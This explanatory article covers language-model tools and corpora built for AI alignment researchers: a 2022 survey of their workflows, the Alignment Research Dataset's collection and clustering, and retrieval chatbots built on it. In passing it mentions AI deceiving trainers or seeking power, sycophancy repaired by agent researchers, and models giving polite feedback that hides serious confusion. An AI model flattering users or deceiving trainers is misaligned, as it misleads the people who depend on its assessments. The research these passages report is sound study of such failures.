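# Language-model tools and corpora built for AI alignment researchers

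## Alignment researchers at work, and the tools they asked for

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and to detect and prevent failures to do so. The field is young, and its members work in universities, AI companies and small institutes, or alone on grants. They often disagree about which problems matter. In the early 2020s, small teams began building tools for these researchers using language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. By then, the models had become good enough at this to draft, summarise and answer questions. The tools include collections of the field's writing, chatbots that answer from such collections, and interfaces for brainstorming and drafting. They compete with general-purpose commercial chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which alignment researchers also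 use. Few of the purpose-built tools became central to the field's practice, and explaining why requires looking first at how these researchers spend their days and where they publish.

### Argument and experiment

In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) divides alignment research into two kinds by method. Conceptual research uses argument, definition and mathematics, without experiments on models. Much of it is deconfusion, the field's term for making a half-understood worry precise, such as the worry that an AI system might deceive its trainers or seek power. Applied research tests such ideas by experiment and adapts existing branches of machine learning to them. For example, an applied researcher might look for a training method that stops a model from flattering its users.

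adamShimi thought the field needed both. Conceptual work alone would leave people with a fine abstract understanding and no way to put it into practice in time, and applied work alone would leave them good at building models with no principled idea of what to guard against. But the balance had shifted. Seven years earlier, on adamShimi's account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose work was squarely conceptual, was pretty much the whole field. By 2021 applied work had far more researchers, publications and prestige, because it fits inside machine learning and uses skills that universities teach. New conceptual researchers were a trickle of people who had read the Alignment Forum, one of the field's main discussion sites, until it made sense to them.

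The line between these kinds of research is not clear-cut. Rob Bensinger, writing from MIRI's perspective, replied that he could not tell where to put software experiments on ideas outside present-day machine learning. He suggested two scales instead of one, the first running from familiar to novel kinds of AI and the second from whiteboard work to coding. adamShimi answered that the split classifies pieces of research, not the people who do them.

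Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), instead defined conceptual research by how people can check it. He calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal methods help much in judging it, so people can only think about it. Einstein's relativity does not count, since physicists could test its predictions and follow its mathematics. A theorem about idealised agents, which is conceptual by adamShimi's test, probably isn't by Carlsmith's. Carlsmith thinks experimental alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of judging.

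Readers pushed back on this in the LessWrong comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*. One pointed out that ordinary science relies on conceptual thinking all the time. The commenter had found two published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10, and believed they conflicted only because one team had made a wrong assumption about what it was measuring, an error that repeating the experiments would never reveal. Carlsmith agreed about the role of thinking but kept his definition, which concerns how research is checked. Another commenter preferred to drop the categories and talk only about whether progress is easy or hard to verify, and Carlsmith had no strong objection.

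For tool builders, how people check the work matters more than how they do it. A bad function written by a coding aid often crashes the program or produces absurd numbers, but a bad argument written with an aid's help causes no visible failure. Its author posts it, and readers may take years to agree that it was bad, if they ever do.

An agent is a language model that takes steps by itself, such as searching, fetching pages or editing files, to finish a task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair alignment failures in an early, partly trained version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In around 60 hours they tried more than 50 solutions and reached alignment scores close to those of the finished Opus 4.8. They could do this because every attempt received a score, which an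 essay on what deception means does not.

The same researchers also removed parts of their set-up one at a time, on the task of reducing sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Without a literature review, the gain fell from 29.4% to 20.7% of the headroom for improvement. Without a shared forum where the five agents read one another's results, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Cutting off internet access made no detectable difference. They ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive. The results may mean that knowing what others have written and found helps even when a researcher can test every idea, and it would presumably help at least as much when no test exists.

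### Why so much of the writing is on forums

Much of the field's conceptual writing appears on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites that run on the same software. Readers vote on posts and debate them in the comments, often within hours. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an attempt to collect and map the field's literature, covered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, where machine-learning researchers share papers before peer review. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Its authors attributed the use of the forum to a wish for speed, but thought it made the research landscape opaque and difficult for young researchers to enter.

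Speed is only part of the explanation, because conceptual researchers have few other places to publish. As far as adamShimi knew, machine-learning conferences and journals almost never publish conceptual alignment work except in workshops, which do little for a researcher's job prospects. A colleague who was optimistic about getting safety papers into the big conferences conceded that some of the best-known theoretical work, such as the proposal to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, was very hard to publish there.

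arXiv is more open, though it has moderators and its own expectations of form. One author who turned a forum essay into an arXiv paper logged 89 hours on the conversion, most of them on further writing, figures and citations that a co-author thought worth having. In 2022 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda submitted a well-regarded forum post there, first as a crude printout and then as a properly typeset document, and the moderators turned down both.

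Much of the field's thinking is published outside the places where academics search. Google Scholar covers forum posts erratically, and at one point it returned posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, a neighbouring site, under the wrong titles. A former research consultant who had compiled evidence summaries for governments and firms recalled that anything outside Google Scholar and the publication archives was almost always left out of the search. Opinions differ on how much this matters. One commenter on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post urging alignment researchers to write for existing academic communities, called it obviously false that academics do not read blog posts, and noted that many peer-reviewed machine-learning papers come with one. An ordinary web search for an alignment topic usually returns the forums near the top. Rewriting a post as a paper also takes time away from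 new research.

Keyword search works if the searcher knows the right words. In a young field, people often reach the same idea separately and name it differently, so keyword search misses the match. One remedy is to represent each text as an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A computer can then find related passages that share no vocabulary. *Researching Alignment Research* represented each article as a list of 768 numbers.

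A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that was the usual reference point in early 2022, could take in roughly 1,500 words at its release, which is less than many forum posts. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, for instance to teach it a field's vocabulary and style. Anyone who has a corpus, such as the Alignment Research Dataset released with *Researching Alignment Research* in June 2022, can search it, train a model on it, or give a model passages from it to base its answers on.

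### The survey of 2022

Before building much else, the team behind that dataset asked researchers what tools they wanted. The team had formed at AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings mostly junior people together on research projects. On 22 March 2022 it announced on LessWrong that it planned a suite of language-model tools for alignment researchers, and it linked to a questionnaire. Its examples were a model that condenses existing research into summaries, one that expands a rough outline into a draft post, and a brainstorming partner that supplies counterexamples and counterarguments. *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment* (jacquesthibs, 2022), published on 19 December, goes through the answers question by question.

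The survey had fifteen optional questions about who the respondents were, how they worked, what they thought of certain proposed tools, and what they would do with almost unlimited help. Twenty-two people responded, but not all answered every question. About half published mainly on the Alignment Forum. The team also interviewed a few researchers.

The survey had only 22 respondents, so each person makes up 4.5% of the sample. Even if the team had drawn names at random, a finding that half of respondents wanted something would be compatible with anything from about 30% to 70% of the field wanting it. Instead, people chose to answer a questionnaire about language-model tools that they had come across online, which probably favours those who already liked the idea. The open answers were also filtered, because jacquesthibs had GPT-3 read them and write down the key points. A survey like this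 can show that a need exists and how respondents experience it, but not how common it is, and its rankings deserve only limited trust.

Respondents spent most of their time reading, talking with colleagues, writing and brainstorming. Conceptual researchers ranked reading forum posts, their comments, and papers first, followed by taking notes to summarise their reading and connect ideas, and then writing posts. They ranked discussion with colleagues much lower, below mathematical proofs. The programmers, who included people in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), spent by far the most time writing and debugging code. They also examined plots of a network's internal values and struggled to get training running across several processors at once.

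Answers varied widely. One interpretability researcher estimated that coding and debugging took 70 to 75% of the time they spent on interpretability work. Another respondent reported spending 45% of their time writing and editing posts, much of which was working out what to think. A third estimated that they spent a fifth of their time staring into space until ideas surfaced, and considered this extremely important. A fourth reported spending 60% of their time thinking alone.

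Several respondents spent the least time on the work they valued most. One spent half their time programming, a fifth reading and 15% developing ideas, but thought the ideas probably had the greatest impact. Another spent less than 2% of their time on discussion and found it the most valuable activity, but did not know enough people to do more of it.

When asked when they got most of their insights, respondents put conversation first, then reading, then writing, with solitary thought and activities like showers and walks further down. The insight often came after the conversation, while they digested it. One respondent takes short prompts from a talk with a colleague, writes them in a notebook, and expands each into notes, branching wherever a point needs more detail. If the result holds up, they turn it into a forum post, which forces them to state their assumptions and draws more feedback.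 Another respondent found writing good for working out ideas but poor for producing new ones, and got little from reading unless they were already thinking about the subject.

According to these answers, researchers spent most of their time reading and writing, so a summariser or drafting aid could save them time. But they got their ideas from talking to people, and software could help with that only by connecting researchers or acting as a colleague. The team similarly concluded that its tools should make it easier to interact with other researchers or with an AI assistant.

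The complaints about bottlenecks fell into familiar groups:

- There was too much to read. Relevant work was hard to find, the ratio of signal to noise was getting worse, and the reading list kept growing.
- Writing was slow, and explaining an idea accessibly was hard.
- New research ideas did not come easily, nor did problems with the right formulation or concrete experiments that would advance a theory.
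- Coding took too long, both the first version and the debugging.

Some also mentioned mathematics, a lack of feedback, and not knowing who was working on what. One person had produced more ideas than anyone could organise, and kept some notes on paper for security, so those notes couldn't be searched. Another thought the biggest obstacle was not knowing whether an idea was any good or worth sharing, which a faster summariser would not solve.

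When the team asked what people used to organise their notes, research and writing, Google Docs got 11 mentions, pen and paper 6, and Roam, a note-taking program that links notes to one another, 5. The note-taking programs Obsidian and Notion got 3 each, as did plain text files and LessWrong's editor. More than a dozen other tools, including the reference manager Zotero, got one or two. Any new tool would have to work alongside shared documents and paper notes. A few people routinely moved their work from Roam or paper into Google Docs and then to the forum, and one complained that Roam made it awkward to move text out.

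### What they wanted, and what they feared

The team then described several possible tools and asked respondents whether each would make them more productive in alignment work. It told them to assume that the tools worked, however unlikely that seemed with GPT-3. The answers therefore show how much respondents wanted working tools, not whether they would have kept using the actual ones.

Respondents agreed most strongly about an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers that would give feedback on their writing. This fits their earlier comments about conversation and about not knowing whether an idea was good. One respondent thought a blend of all the favourites would be better than any single one. This is also the hardest of the proposals to do well, for a reason that a commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave three years later. If a model names a key concept that an analysis is missing,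 a researcher can usually check the claim, but if it approves the draft, there is nothing to check. The commenter had already seen models give polite feedback that did not mention a serious confusion, so a simulated mentor's approval would be its least reliable feedback.

Summaries of alignment research were also popular, which is unsurprising given how much researchers have to read. But when the team announced the survey, one reader wondered about fine-tuning a model on the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new work in the field, and guessed that it would do badly even on blog posts. The reader hoped to be wrong, since such a model might save some time.

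The least popular idea was a mirror of the Alignment Forum on which GPT would write the posts and comments, and humans would vote on which ones belonged on the real forum. One respondent thought it would be entertaining and probably distracting. Others had a more serious objection, which applied to every writing aid on the list. They worried that if drafting became easy, the forum would fill with "undigested thoughts", and researchers who already had too much to read would find it harder to pick out the good material. Newcomers with good ideas would suffer most, because nobody would notice them.

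People also proposed tools of their own:

- a chatbot attached to a post or paper that answers questions about it
- better search and recommendations for alignment research
- an assistant that rewrites a passage in the middle of a draft, with regard to what comes before and after it
- a mathematics specialist that turns an intuition into a formal statement, suggests conjectures and tries to prove them
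- an argument map that splits a large question into smaller ones, with candidate answers from a model and, ideally, a link to automated theorem proving

In the interviews, researchers asked that any question-answering tool cite the papers behind its answers. One wanted to see only what each new paper added to their earlier reading. Another suggested margin comments, as in Google Docs, to show which sentence each comment referred to. These requests were more modest than the mathematics specialist, and builders could start on several of them with methods available at the time, by searching a corpus and passing the results to a model.

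Respondents also said what they would do with hundreds of copies of themselves or of a favourite researcher. Answers included analysing a small neural network until they understood it completely, then doing the same with larger ones, and searching distant fields of mathematics for anything useful. One respondent would have a few copies do nothing but reject bad proposals, and thought GPT-3 could already do this.

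Two respondents doubted that tools for alignment researchers would help much. One expected that the most valuable tools on the list would need models so capable that the help would come too late. The other read little on the Alignment Forum, because most of it seemed to miss the core of the problem, and followed a few people instead. This respondent thought that tools for digesting large bodies of scientific literature would speed up alignment less than they would speed up other research, some of it harmful. They suggested that the bottleneck might be understanding strange, half-formed ideas from a few people who know what they are doing. If so, a well-indexed corpus would not address the main obstacle. Evidence from 22 people does not settle the question, but the high value respondents put on conversation is consistent with this view.

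jacquesthibs and the team had an answer to the worry about timing. They were building early on purpose, to learn what was useful before stronger models existed. Their target was what they called GPT-(N-1), which seems to mean the last generation before a model powerful enough to be dangerous. When it arrived they wanted it to produce "extremely high-quality alignment work right out of the gate", both by helping researchers and by doing some of the research itself. They also wanted alignment researchers to get more than their share of the benefit in the first six months after its release, which was one reason they meant to keep most of the project private. They hoped that the tools would be useful sooner than that. Failing that, they wanted to have interface code, a data pipeline and engineers ready to start.

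## The Alignment Research Dataset: how it was collected, sorted and kept up

Before 2022, anyone who wanted an overview of alignment writing relied on lists that one or two people maintained in their spare time. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, published one of the most thorough. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They tried to include every formal publication from 2016 to 2020 by seventeen safety-focused organisations, about 360 items in all. They added roughly 570 other items, including blog posts, older work and papers from other institutions, without trying to be complete. They wanted to help donors compare organisations and give later reviewers a starting point.

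Riedel and Deibel found papers by asking organisations what they had produced and by reading the references of review articles, so they tended to miss researchers outside those organisations. A machine-learning researcher pointed out in the comments that the list included a paper Dan Hendrycks wrote with DeepMind co-authors but not another he led that year, which had four times the citations and no DeepMind co-author. Riedel accepted that the list favoured safety organisations and asked for a method that would find more papers per hour of work. Following citations from paper to paper took too long and needed expertise that neither he nor Deibel had. Riedel also said that a layman couldn't tell which papers were notable, and that the database was "a personal side project, not my day job". He and Deibel told a reader that most of the work was corresponding with authors and classifying papers.

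The database was a reference library plus spreadsheets, which are awkward to browse. Ozzie Gooen's *AI Safety Papers* added a search page with filters for authors and organisations. One visitor, who described trying it step by step, found the site fast and neat and thought the summaries beside the papers were an advantage over Google Scholar. But they found little on their own research topic and no list of tags, and did not expect to use the site. Its data stopped in December 2020, and a later commenter asked whether anyone could add papers from the past couple of years.

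The summaries on that site came largely from Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter. Its editor expected to keep adding links but not to keep up with the summaries, because he thought a full-time researcher did more good by doing research. So by 2021 the field had an increasingly outdated bibliography and good summaries of a shrinking share of the literature. Neither included the full text, which a language model needs to search the literature or learn from it.

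### Collecting the texts

The Alignment Research Dataset (ARD), like the survey of tool use, came out of the sixth AI Safety Camp. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the formal account of the project behind *Researching Alignment Research*. Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith and Jacques Thibodeau (the jacquesthibs of the survey) shared the main work, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds of Conjecture, an alignment company. They complained that earlier catalogues left out relevant sources, were out of date and were hard for a program to read. The last complaint holds for the articles themselves, but it is a little unfair to Riedel and Deibel, who offered their list in several machine-readable formats.

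| Source | Documents |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| arXiv papers chosen by hand | 707 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Alignment Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Reports and papers not on arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |
| LessWrong posts | about 28,250 |
| arXiv papers that the hand-chosen ones cite | 1,679 |
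| arXiv papers on quantum physics | 1,000 |
| arXiv papers that the team's classifier picked out | 4,621 |

The team regarded the first eight rows as alignment writing, about 6,100 of some 41,600 documents. It used the LessWrong posts, the cited papers and the quantum physics material for comparison. The 4,621 papers in the last row were added late, picked out by a program that the team had trained to recognise alignment research. Kirchner and colleagues put the whole collection at about 89 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read, or 54 million words. That is over 35,000 times what GPT-3 could take in at once, so nobody could give a model the whole collection and ask questions about it.

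Each type of source needed its own program. For the forums, the team downloaded posts from GreaterWrong, an alternative site with the same content, and dropped only those tagged "event", which announce meetups. It did this twice, on 21 March 2022 for the analysis and on 4 June for the published dataset. For blogs, it took every article from sites it judged relevant. It converted e-books to plain text with pandoc, a document converter, and used grobid, which extracts text from academic PDFs, for reports that existed only as PDFs. It matched each newsletter summary to the article it described. For talks that didn't already have transcripts, the team ran the recordings through a speech-to-text service and paid contractors to correct the spelling and formatting. *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), the guide to version 1.0, includes an appeal for volunteers to help with the transcripts, so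 the cleaning was unfinished at release.

The arXiv papers were the most selectively chosen part of the dataset. The team started from Riedel and Deibel's database and added two other bibliographies, the papers mentioned in the newsletter and some it had found itself. It then filtered strictly, to leave in as few papers unrelated to alignment as possible.

Collection was much less strict elsewhere, since taking a whole site means taking everything on it. The *alignment research dataset* code repository contains saved copies of articles from Distill, an online machine learning journal. Some are about interpretability, but others, such as "A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks" and "Why Momentum Really Works", have little to do with alignment. Arbital, one of the wikis, hosted mathematics lessons beside its articles on AI risk. Years later, *Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms*, a collection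 of training data, reused an Arbital page from the ARD that defines a mathematical operation, with the label "Unrelated". Such pages do little harm in a search tool, because a question about deceptive models is unlikely to bring up a lesson on sets. They matter more to anyone who trains a model on the whole collection believing it is all alignment research.

Finished documents also leave out most of the work. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for collecting data on the process of alignment research, because a model meant to do the research would learn more from watching people do it. Papers and posts are easy to collect, but abandoned drafts and the conversations that survey respondents valued so highly seldom become public.

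### Five clusters

Kirchner and colleagues next looked for subfields in the literature without defining them in advance. They used only the Alignment Forum posts and the hand-chosen arXiv papers, because these were the largest collections and had a consistent form.

The team first used SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that learned from citations which scientific papers are related, to turn each article into an embedding of 768 numbers. SPECTER reads a title and an abstract, but forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead. A post that opens with an anecdote and reaches its argument later would therefore be placed incorrectly among the other articles.

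The team then grouped the embeddings with k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres, k, among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. More groups always bring points closer to their centres, so researchers usually plot the remaining distance against k and choose the value where the curve flattens. The team chose five groups and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective.

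UMAP, a separate method, produced the picture by compressing the 768 numbers to two in a way meant to keep neighbours together. Because the picture comes first in the paper, one reader assumed the team had clustered the two-dimensional map and asked whether this had lost important information. An author replied that k-means had used all 768 numbers. The slight overlap between clusters on the map is a sign of this, since k-means on two coordinates would have produced clean borders.

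The labels came afterwards, from people who skimmed the articles and looked at who had written most of them:

| Cluster | Articles | Subject | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Deconfusion and formal groundwork | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out human preferences and keeping AI systems from acting against them | Stuart Armstrong (54) |
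| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually after training by reward | Sergey Levine (55) |
| AI governance | 383 | The politics, economics and ethics of the move to advanced AI | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |

These sizes add up to 3,201, but the forum and arXiv collections together hold only 2,845 articles. Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the extra 356. The two download dates can't account for them, because the March download used for the analysis should have been smaller than the June one. The total may include duplicates or articles from another source. The proportions are probably about right, but the exact counts are unreliable.

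SPECTER's input did not include authors' names, yet different people dominated different clusters, which is some evidence that the clusters correspond to real research communities. Armstrong is the exception, ranking among the five most prolific authors in four of the clusters. Authorship was most unequal in the alignment foundations cluster, where a few people wrote a large share of the articles. The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has written the same number of articles and close to 1 when one person has written nearly all of them.

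Some of the structure may have come from formatting, though. Forum posts and arXiv papers tended to occupy different parts of the map, and the team named the difference in formatting as a bias in the embeddings. Because the forum leaned towards theory and arXiv towards applied work, k-means could have been separating styles of writing as well as subjects. Even the strict list also defined the field broadly, since Levine, a robotics and reinforcement-learning researcher, was at the top of agent alignment.

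The team listed several more limits. Using only the two big sources could miss whole lines of research, although many blog posts and reports also appear on the forum in some form. Counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about, and people may leave some important topics unpublished because they consider the information dangerous. Articles in one cluster may share vocabulary without sharing a method or an agenda. Any description would also age quickly, because the field had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year to over 400 since 2017. Part of that growth reflects a change in where people published, since the Alignment Forum only opened in 2018.

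### A filter for new papers

The dataset showed a suspiciously sharp drop in arXiv papers after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept increasing. Riedel and Deibel had found a similar drop, from 73 formal technical papers by safety organisations in 2019 to 50 in 2020. They considered the pandemic, papers that had not yet reached them and a move to blog posts as possible causes, but could not settle on one. Kirchner and colleagues attributed the drop in their dataset to how they had collected papers, since several of their starting lists dated from 2020 or earlier.

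To fill the gap they trained a classifier. Its examples of alignment research were the 707 hand-chosen papers, and its counterexamples were the 1,679 papers that those papers cited but that were not on the list themselves. The method was logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds them up with a constant, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

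Here x is the article's embedding, and w and b are the weights and constant fitted during training. The team trained the classifier on 80% of the papers and tested it on the other 20%, where it reached an AUC of 0.75. It gave low scores to 1,000 papers on quantum physics and high scores to posts from the Alignment Forum.

AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen alignment paper higher than a randomly chosen cited paper. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. At 0.75, the classifier puts one pair in four in the wrong order. Kirchner and colleagues call this good performance, and it is respectable for ranking papers. How well the classifier works as a filter also depends on how rare the wanted papers are.

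As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 papers are on alignment, and that the filter's cutoff lets through 25% of those and 5% of the rest. (An AUC of 0.75 gives about this pair of rates if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.) The filter then returns 250 alignment papers and 2,450 others, so about nine in ten of the papers it returns are irrelevant, and it misses 750 alignment papers. If it let through only 0.5% of the rest and still 25% of the alignment papers, it would return 245 irrelevant papers, and about half of the result would be on alignment.

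The real filter was probably better than the gloomier case suggests, because its test was hard. Papers that alignment researchers cite resemble alignment papers far more than an average AI paper does. Some may even have been alignment papers missing from the list, and the test would have counted their high scores as mistakes.

The team applied the classifier to every paper in the cs.AI section of arXiv, where most alignment papers appear. Most scored near 0%, and a smaller group scored near 100%. After looking at the scores of forum posts and skimming papers, the team set the cutoff at 75% and added every paper above it. This added the 4,621 papers in the table, so the classifier had selected about 87% of the dataset's alignment papers from arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues do not report checking a sample of these papers by hand, which would have taken a few hours and shown roughly how many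 belonged.

With the new papers included, arXiv output rose as steeply as the forum's, and the team took this as confirmation that the fall had been an artefact. It very likely was, since their lists were old. But the steep rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because cs.AI was growing fast, and a filter that lets through a fixed share of irrelevant papers would show growth even if alignment research had not grown. The team also redrew the map with the added papers and found the five clusters still in separate regions. It did not run k-means again, and one author acknowledged that the clusters might look slightly different if it had.

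Users of version 1.0 who distrusted the classifier used to filter arXiv papers could keep only the hand-picked ones. According to the version's guide, each arXiv record included the classifier's score, a mark if a person had labelled the paper as alignment research, and a citation level, which was 0 for curated papers and 1 for papers they cited.

### Three prototypes

Kirchner and colleagues presented three small tools built on the collection. One was a clickable version of the map that displayed an article's title when the user selected its point.

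The team also fine-tuned GPT-J on the Alignment Research Dataset and designed a prompt that made it write short summaries of articles. Respondents to the team's survey had asked for something like this. GPT-J is an openly available model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

The last program compared articles. A user pasted in the address of an Alignment Forum post, and the program fetched the text, turned it into a SPECTER embedding and looked up the nearest embeddings in the collection. An "Explain" button next to each result sent the abstracts of both articles to an OpenAI model, which described their similarities and differences. This comes close to the interviewee's wish to see only what a new paper adds, and it needs no keywords.

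The paper includes a picture of each prototype but no measurements of how well they worked. The team hoped to develop them further, believed that tools made for this community "might reach broad adoption", and promised regular updates to the analysis.

### Upkeep since 2022

Volunteers at AISafety.info took over the dataset and its code under the name StampyAI. The site answers newcomers' questions about AI risk and grew out of a project named Stampy. The volunteers published the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The dataset now had to supply their chatbot with current material, so they wrote a process that regularly fetches new articles from chosen sources into a database. They also favoured quality over quantity.

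The resulting dataset was much smaller. *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the description page on Hugging Face, listed 14,271 entries in October 2024, about a third of the original number. Most of the LessWrong posts were gone. The 2022 team had included everything except event notices, but the volunteers took "selected posts" from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The records include each post's karma, a score based on readers' votes, which suggests that posts needed a minimum score to be included, though the page doesn't give one. Selecting by votes would take little effort and remove a lot of noise, but it would also favour authors whom readers already know. The survey's respondents had worried that good ideas from newcomers would go unnoticed.

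The sources changed too. Quantum physics and a few of the more distant blogs disappeared. By May 2025, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* had added the blogs of OpenAI and the research collective EleutherAI, Anthropic's interpretability articles, the reading list of a well-known introductory course, more YouTube channels, and the ML Safety Newsletter, which a reader had requested when the team announced the dataset. The volunteers also warned that the LessWrong posts overweight "doom and existential risk", and advised caution when training models on them.

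When O'Connell's *add loader script* changed how programs load the data, the page still explained that papers scoring over 75% on the SPECTER-based classifier had been included. The later page's list of fields includes neither that score nor the mark for papers that a person had approved, so users can no longer filter that way for only the hand-picked arXiv papers.

Updates to the public copy then stopped. In August 2024, the page for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* listed the latest uploads as nine months old, which dates them to around November 2023, and the files for blogs and YouTube were older still. The count of 14,271 probably predates those uploads, because the volunteers have to recompute it themselves whenever the data change and had last edited the page in about August 2023. The files also add up to about 440 megabytes, while the page gives 485 for a full download. The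 count was still 14,271 in October 2024 and in May 2025.

StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* loads its data with a custom program. Hugging Face does not run such programs for visitors, so it disabled the preview and asked for the data to be converted to a standard format.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (Corm, 2026) describes a database that Corm, a former quantitative trader new to the field, built after failing to find relevant papers and datasets by ordinary means. Corm asked Claude to find as many safety papers and lists of papers as it could, which yielded about 350. Collecting every paper that cited at least three of these gave about 8,000 candidates. Claude then read, summarised and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety, and the database has since grown to nearly 4,000.

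This approach avoids some of the weaknesses of the 2022 method. It follows citations forward, so it finds work newer than its starting list, and it uses Claude to classify each candidate rather than a weighted sum of 768 numbers. Corm gives no error rate for Claude's judgements either, and considers most of the papers insubstantial. The method depends on the 350 papers it began with, covers 2020 and 2021 thinly, and misses most writing without an arXiv page, including much of the forum writing that was the largest part of the ARD's core.

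In the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, one commenter asked whether Claude's search had turned up the ARD. A maintainer replied that the Hugging Face version was out of date and that they had hesitated to update it "for reasons that seem silly now". The maintainer thought the code mattered more, but it needed work, they were the main bottleneck, and other projects came first. The code also did not collect comments, which is a large gap because much of the field's debate happens in them. The maintainer encouraged Corm to take whatever was useful, and Corm has since begun using the code as the starting point for adding LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts to the new database.

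## Chatbots that answer questions from the alignment literature

In early 2023, nine months after its release, the ARD was far too large for any model's context window. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoids this limit by searching the collection for short passages related to a question and giving them to a language model, which writes an answer from them with links to the originals. Two groups built RAG chatbots on the ARD in 2023, and the second started from the first group's work.

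### A $5,000 bounty

ArthurB (2023), in *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, offered LessWrong's readers $5,000 for the best conversational agent on AI risk built by the end of March. Many people were becoming aware of the subject and, in his view, going through the same mistaken ideas. He thought a long list of common objections with answers would help, and that a chatbot would help more. He suggested indexing LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, good papers, blogs and books, and connecting the index to ChatGPT. He wanted the chatbot for newcomers and did not expect it to change the course of safety research. Most of the later design choices follow from this focus on newcomers.

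Commenters disagreed about the method. One tried an imitation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, on a site that lets users chat with simulated characters. ArthurB replied that he wanted something closer to a summary of the relevant passages. He thought this was more likely to fail by being irrelevant than by contradicting what people on the forum believed. Another commenter would have preferred a carefully edited list of questions and answers to "even a somewhat good chatbot". A third guessed that GPT-4, which OpenAI released while the contest was running, would do at least as well as anything built on weaker models if someone pasted a few key essays into its context window.

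Three students at McGill University, Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, entered a site called AlignmentSearch, but ArthurB gave the prize money to a user named laserfiche. He called laserfiche's entry the best and the only one, although several other people had posted entries in the same thread. One entrant gave up after hours of trying to see exactly what text the program was sending to OpenAI.

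The volunteers at AISafety.info, founded by the AI safety YouTuber Rob Miles, also entered a prototype. They had been planning to use a model fine-tuned on alignment writing, but chose RAG because it needed no training and the contest had a deadline. *Chatbot with Your Data* (2023), a developer's account of the project, describes a prototype built in a couple of days from parts of an older program. That program answered questions by picking out a few words from a passage, which was slow and never satisfying. The new version became practical when OpenAI let programmers use the model behind ChatGPT on 1 March 2023. By 13 April the volunteers had five rival prototypes, listed in the slides for *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), and they began combining them.

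### How a question becomes an answer

The builders prepare the collection in advance, and the program then goes through the same few steps for every question. An example from the McGill students illustrates these steps well: "What is Paul Christiano's view on interpretability research?" Christiano is one of the field's best-known researchers, and his writing is spread across forums, papers and a blog.

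The first step in building AlignmentSearch was to load the texts, which the ARD had already collected. The students removed LessWrong posts with negative karma to make the bot less likely to repeat foolish ones. They kept posts unrelated to AI and were glad they did, because a user could describe a cognitive bias and get its name.

The program then splits each document into blocks of around 220 tokens (about 150 words, or a paragraph or two), plus some padding. Short blocks can be matched more precisely, because the embedding of a long text has to represent all its topics at once. But they also break up long arguments. If Christiano sets out a view in one paragraph and rejects it in the next, a search can return the first without the second.

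Splitting also separates a paragraph from its byline, and people rarely name themselves in their own arguments, so the students attached the author and title to every block before embedding it. A paragraph by Christiano about inspecting neural networks will then match a question about Christiano's views on interpretability, even if his name isn't in it. The students did not mention attaching a date. If they didn't, the model can't reliably tell his old positions from his current ones and may blend the two.

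AlignmentSearch then embedded the blocks with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which represents each block as 1,536 numbers. The students reported that embedding the whole 1.2-gigabyte dataset cost about $50. OpenAI charged $0.0004 per thousand tokens at the time, so the 89 million tokens that Kirchner and colleagues counted in the ARD would have cost $35.60. Allowing 30 extra tokens per block for author, title and padding brings the total to about 101 million tokens and $40, which is close to the reported figure. At four characters per token, though, 1.2 gigabytes of plain text would be around 300 million tokens and would cost $120, so much of the file was probably something other than text to embed. The students noted that the new model was roughly 500 times cheaper than its predecessor. At the old price, their $50 job would have cost about $25,000.

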